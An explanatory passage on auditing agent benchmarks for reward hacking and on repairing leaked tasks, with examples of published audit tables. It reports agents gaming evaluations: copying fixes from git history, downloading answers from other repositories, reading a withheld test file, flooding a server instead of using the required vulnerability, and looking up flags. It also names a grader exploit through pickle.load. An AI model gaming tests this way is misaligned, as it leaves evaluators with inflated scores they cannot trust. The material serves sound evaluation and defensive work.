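Luo and colleagues audit the new runs. When they find a loophole, they make the smallest change that closes it and rebuild the task. They check that the reference solution still earns full credit and replay the recorded exploit to make sure it fails. Agents then attempt the repaired task from scratch, and the same judges read any new passes. Luo and colleagues describe three repairs.

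One repair was to the Ansible locale task, where Claude Opus 4.7 had copied the fix from the project's history. A field of set-up commands in the task's configuration file also named the change containing the fix, but the harness never ran those commands, so deleting the field would not have closed the leak. The agent could reach the fix through the original container's 692 git references, which are names for saved versions of the code. The successful repairs used containers with one reference and no copy of the fix.

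This is a common risk when a benchmark moves between harnesses, because one harness may ignore a setting that another enforces. Whoever makes a repair should check it from inside the environment the agent will use.

The second repair was to the robot task from Agents' Last Exam, where three models had downloaded the description file from different repositories. The researchers cut off all outside network access, because blocking only those addresses would have left any other copies available. Each model then had three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. In that run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to read the robot's 3D model files, worked out the position of each joint from their shapes, and matched the hidden reference on all 11 joints.

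That pass shows that an agent can still do the task. If a repair leaves no honest pass, Luo and colleagues report the task as sealed but not yet ready for reuse. A failure on a task like this can also be a near miss. In one failed attempt, the description scored 0.97 out of 1 in the grader's report.

The third repair, on another SWE-bench Pro task, removed the agent's access to a protected change through git. The recorded command no longer worked when replayed, so the repair appeared successful. But a readable copy of a withheld test remained elsewhere in the container, and one of seven fresh attempts found and read it. After the researchers deleted the copy, further attempts by two models produced one honest pass, and no attempt reached the protected material.

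A replay can therefore show only that the agent's earlier route is closed. Fresh attempts can reveal other routes, but a few clean attempts are weak evidence that no other routes exist. If agents would find a remaining route in one out of seven attempts, there is a 29% chance that eight attempts would all miss it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 20 attempts. For this reason, Luo and colleagues limit their claim to the agents, harnesses and number of attempts they tested.

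Some loopholes are in the grader. *BenchShield* describes a recurring one in which the grader opens the agent's submission with a function such as Python's pickle.load, which can run code hidden in the file. Removing git history wouldn't fix this. The grader would need to accept a format that holds only data, or open the file somewhere the code can't affect the result.

Maintainers can also look for loopholes before a model exploits them in an ordinary run. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a cycle in which one model attacks a task, another changes the grader to reject the attack, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. Of 1,968 command-line tasks, 16% were open to attack. The cycle stopped all known attacks on the first level of KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU code. On Terminal-Bench, it reduced the success rate of documented exploits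 only from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks made without hints from 39% to 17%. One likely reason for the difference is that KernelBench's problems share a grader, while each Terminal-Bench task has its own.

Evaluators can close loopholes without making honest work harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tighter environments cut the share of runs with exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. But the robot task became harder after its repair, so evaluators should check each repair for this effect.

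### The cost of cutting off the internet

Blocking the internet prevents many ways of cheating at once, but agents also use it for ordinary work. In CAISI's evaluations, they mostly used it to install software. On hacking tasks, they also used resources that a human security researcher would use, including documentation and FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers that helps with some cryptography problems.

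An agent that can't install common packages may fail for reasons unrelated to the skill under test. On the repaired robot task, Fable 5 tried to install a standard library for 3D models, couldn't, and had to write its own replacement. It succeeded, but a weaker agent that understood the geometry equally well might have got stuck. Evaluators can prevent some of these failures by installing common packages before they disconnect the container.

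CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but for hacking evaluations it allows package installation and access to a list of approved websites. The difference makes sense because a software-repair task usually comes with the code the agent needs, whereas hacking involves looking things up. A government that wants to know the most a model could do shouldn't remove the model's usual tools.

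A list of approved sites needs regular checking, because one of the sites may host a solution. If a task needs open internet access to be realistic, the evaluator can leave the connection on and judge each pass from its transcript, though this requires more reading.

Jain also warns against removing the internet or project history from every test, since some tests are meant to measure how well an agent uses these resources. An evaluator could run such a test with and without access and publish both scores. The difference would show how much the agent gains from access, but someone would still have to read transcripts to learn how much of the gain came from finding finished answers.

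### Clearer rules

In some of the invalid passes that CAISI found, the models broke no written rule. CAISI's instructions for Cybench did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs. Its instructions for CVE-Bench did not say that the agent had to use the specified vulnerability to cause the required effect, so GPT-4o could flood a server and still follow every instruction.

CAISI rewrote the prompts. The CVE-Bench instructions now allow source code, require the agent to exploit the described vulnerability, and state that an attempt using a generic denial-of-service attack will count as a failure. CAISI also puts rules in labelled blocks and keeps hints and suggestions out of them, so that a model can distinguish requirements from advice.

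An unenforced rule can make a comparison less fair. If two models are equally capable and only one obeys a ban on searching for answers, the other will score higher. CAISI therefore recommends checking transcripts for violations or adding a judge to the scoring. Preventing violations is better where possible, because a judge will miss some cases.

New instructions also change the test, even if the tasks stay the same. In Jain's runs, telling the model to keep working without stopping increased the number of hacking attempts. Evaluators who change a rule should rerun every model with the new wording instead of applying the new rule to old transcripts, because an agent that broke a rule it was never given might well have behaved differently had it been told.

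### What to publish

A reader should be able to see how the evaluators got from the original score to the corrected one. For the 500 runs in the earlier sampling example, with an invented result for the rerun, the report could contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original score | 320 of 500 runs passed (64%) |
| How the auditors chose runs | All 40 passes with a warning sign, and a random 60 of the other 280 |
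| Who read them | Two engineers, working separately, who did not know the model's name |
| Verdicts | 21 invalid, 79 valid, none unclear |
| Corrected score | 57.6% with invalid passes counted as failures (95% interval: 52.8% to 59.4%) |
| Configuration | Model version, harness, full instructions, network access, limits and container version |
| Score after repair | 305 of 500 (61%), with the later git history removed |

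The report has to give the verdict counts together with how the auditors chose the runs, or readers may apply "21 invalid out of 100" to all the passes. If a language model judged the runs, the report should also name the model, include its prompt and say how often its verdicts matched people's.

Luo and colleagues' tables are a good example of how to report comparisons between systems. For each model and benchmark, they list the number of attempts per task, the numbers of tasks tried and passed, the violations, and the other unearned passes, with intervals for the rates. Readers can use these counts to recalculate a rate with a different denominator, such as all tasks tried instead of tasks passed.

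*OWE-Bench* shows a good way to handle disputed cases. Its published audit data list every deliberate exploit attempt the reviewers found, along with the reward each run received. They also list eleven borderline cases that the reviewers did not count, such as a run in which the agent briefly edited a local build script. Each has a run identifier and step numbers, so a reader with a stricter standard can look them up and change the total.

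Transcripts are the most useful thing to publish because outsiders can use them to find faults the evaluators missed. They can also reveal differences in set-up, such as the unequal internet access CAISI noticed on SWE-bench Verified. But a transcript of a passing run usually contains a solution, which later agents may find online or learn in training. CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. Evaluators who can't release any transcripts can still publish their configurations and review methods.

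### The same audit for every model

If evaluators audit only one model in a comparison, they will usually lower that model's score and leave its rivals' scores inflated. Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repair tasks in several programming languages, show how much this can matter. All four models in the table ran in both harnesses:

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
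| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Max | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

If someone suspicious of Opus 4.8's high score reran only that model in the strict harness, they would compare its new score of 82.0% with Opus 4.7's original 84.8% and conclude that the newer model was worse. When both models run in the strict harness, Opus 4.8 scores 1.6 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

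The restrictions reversed another ranking. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, was 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard harness and 4.5 points behind it in the strict one. On SWE-bench Pro, Composer had the largest drop Jain measured, from 74.7% to 54.0%. That result is more credible because Cursor had a commercial reason not to publish it.

Giving every model the same audit means using the same instructions, access, screen, rules for choosing runs and standard for an invalid pass. The number of invalid passes found and the points subtracted can still differ between models. If a warning sign leads the auditors to read extra runs by one model, they should look for that sign in the other models' runs too.

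Repairs also have to reach everyone who uses the benchmark. SWE-bench's maintainers removed later git history from their containers, but Cursor was still using copies it had made before the change. Poolside, which used repaired containers for the scores in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, also sent its fixes to the maintainers of the affected benchmarks. Until other developers adopt such fixes, scores from repaired copies will appear alongside inflated scores from the original. A leaderboard can give each repaired version a new number and rank models only against others tested on the same version. If a company has withdrawn an older model and nobody can rerun it, the model's score should stay with the old version.
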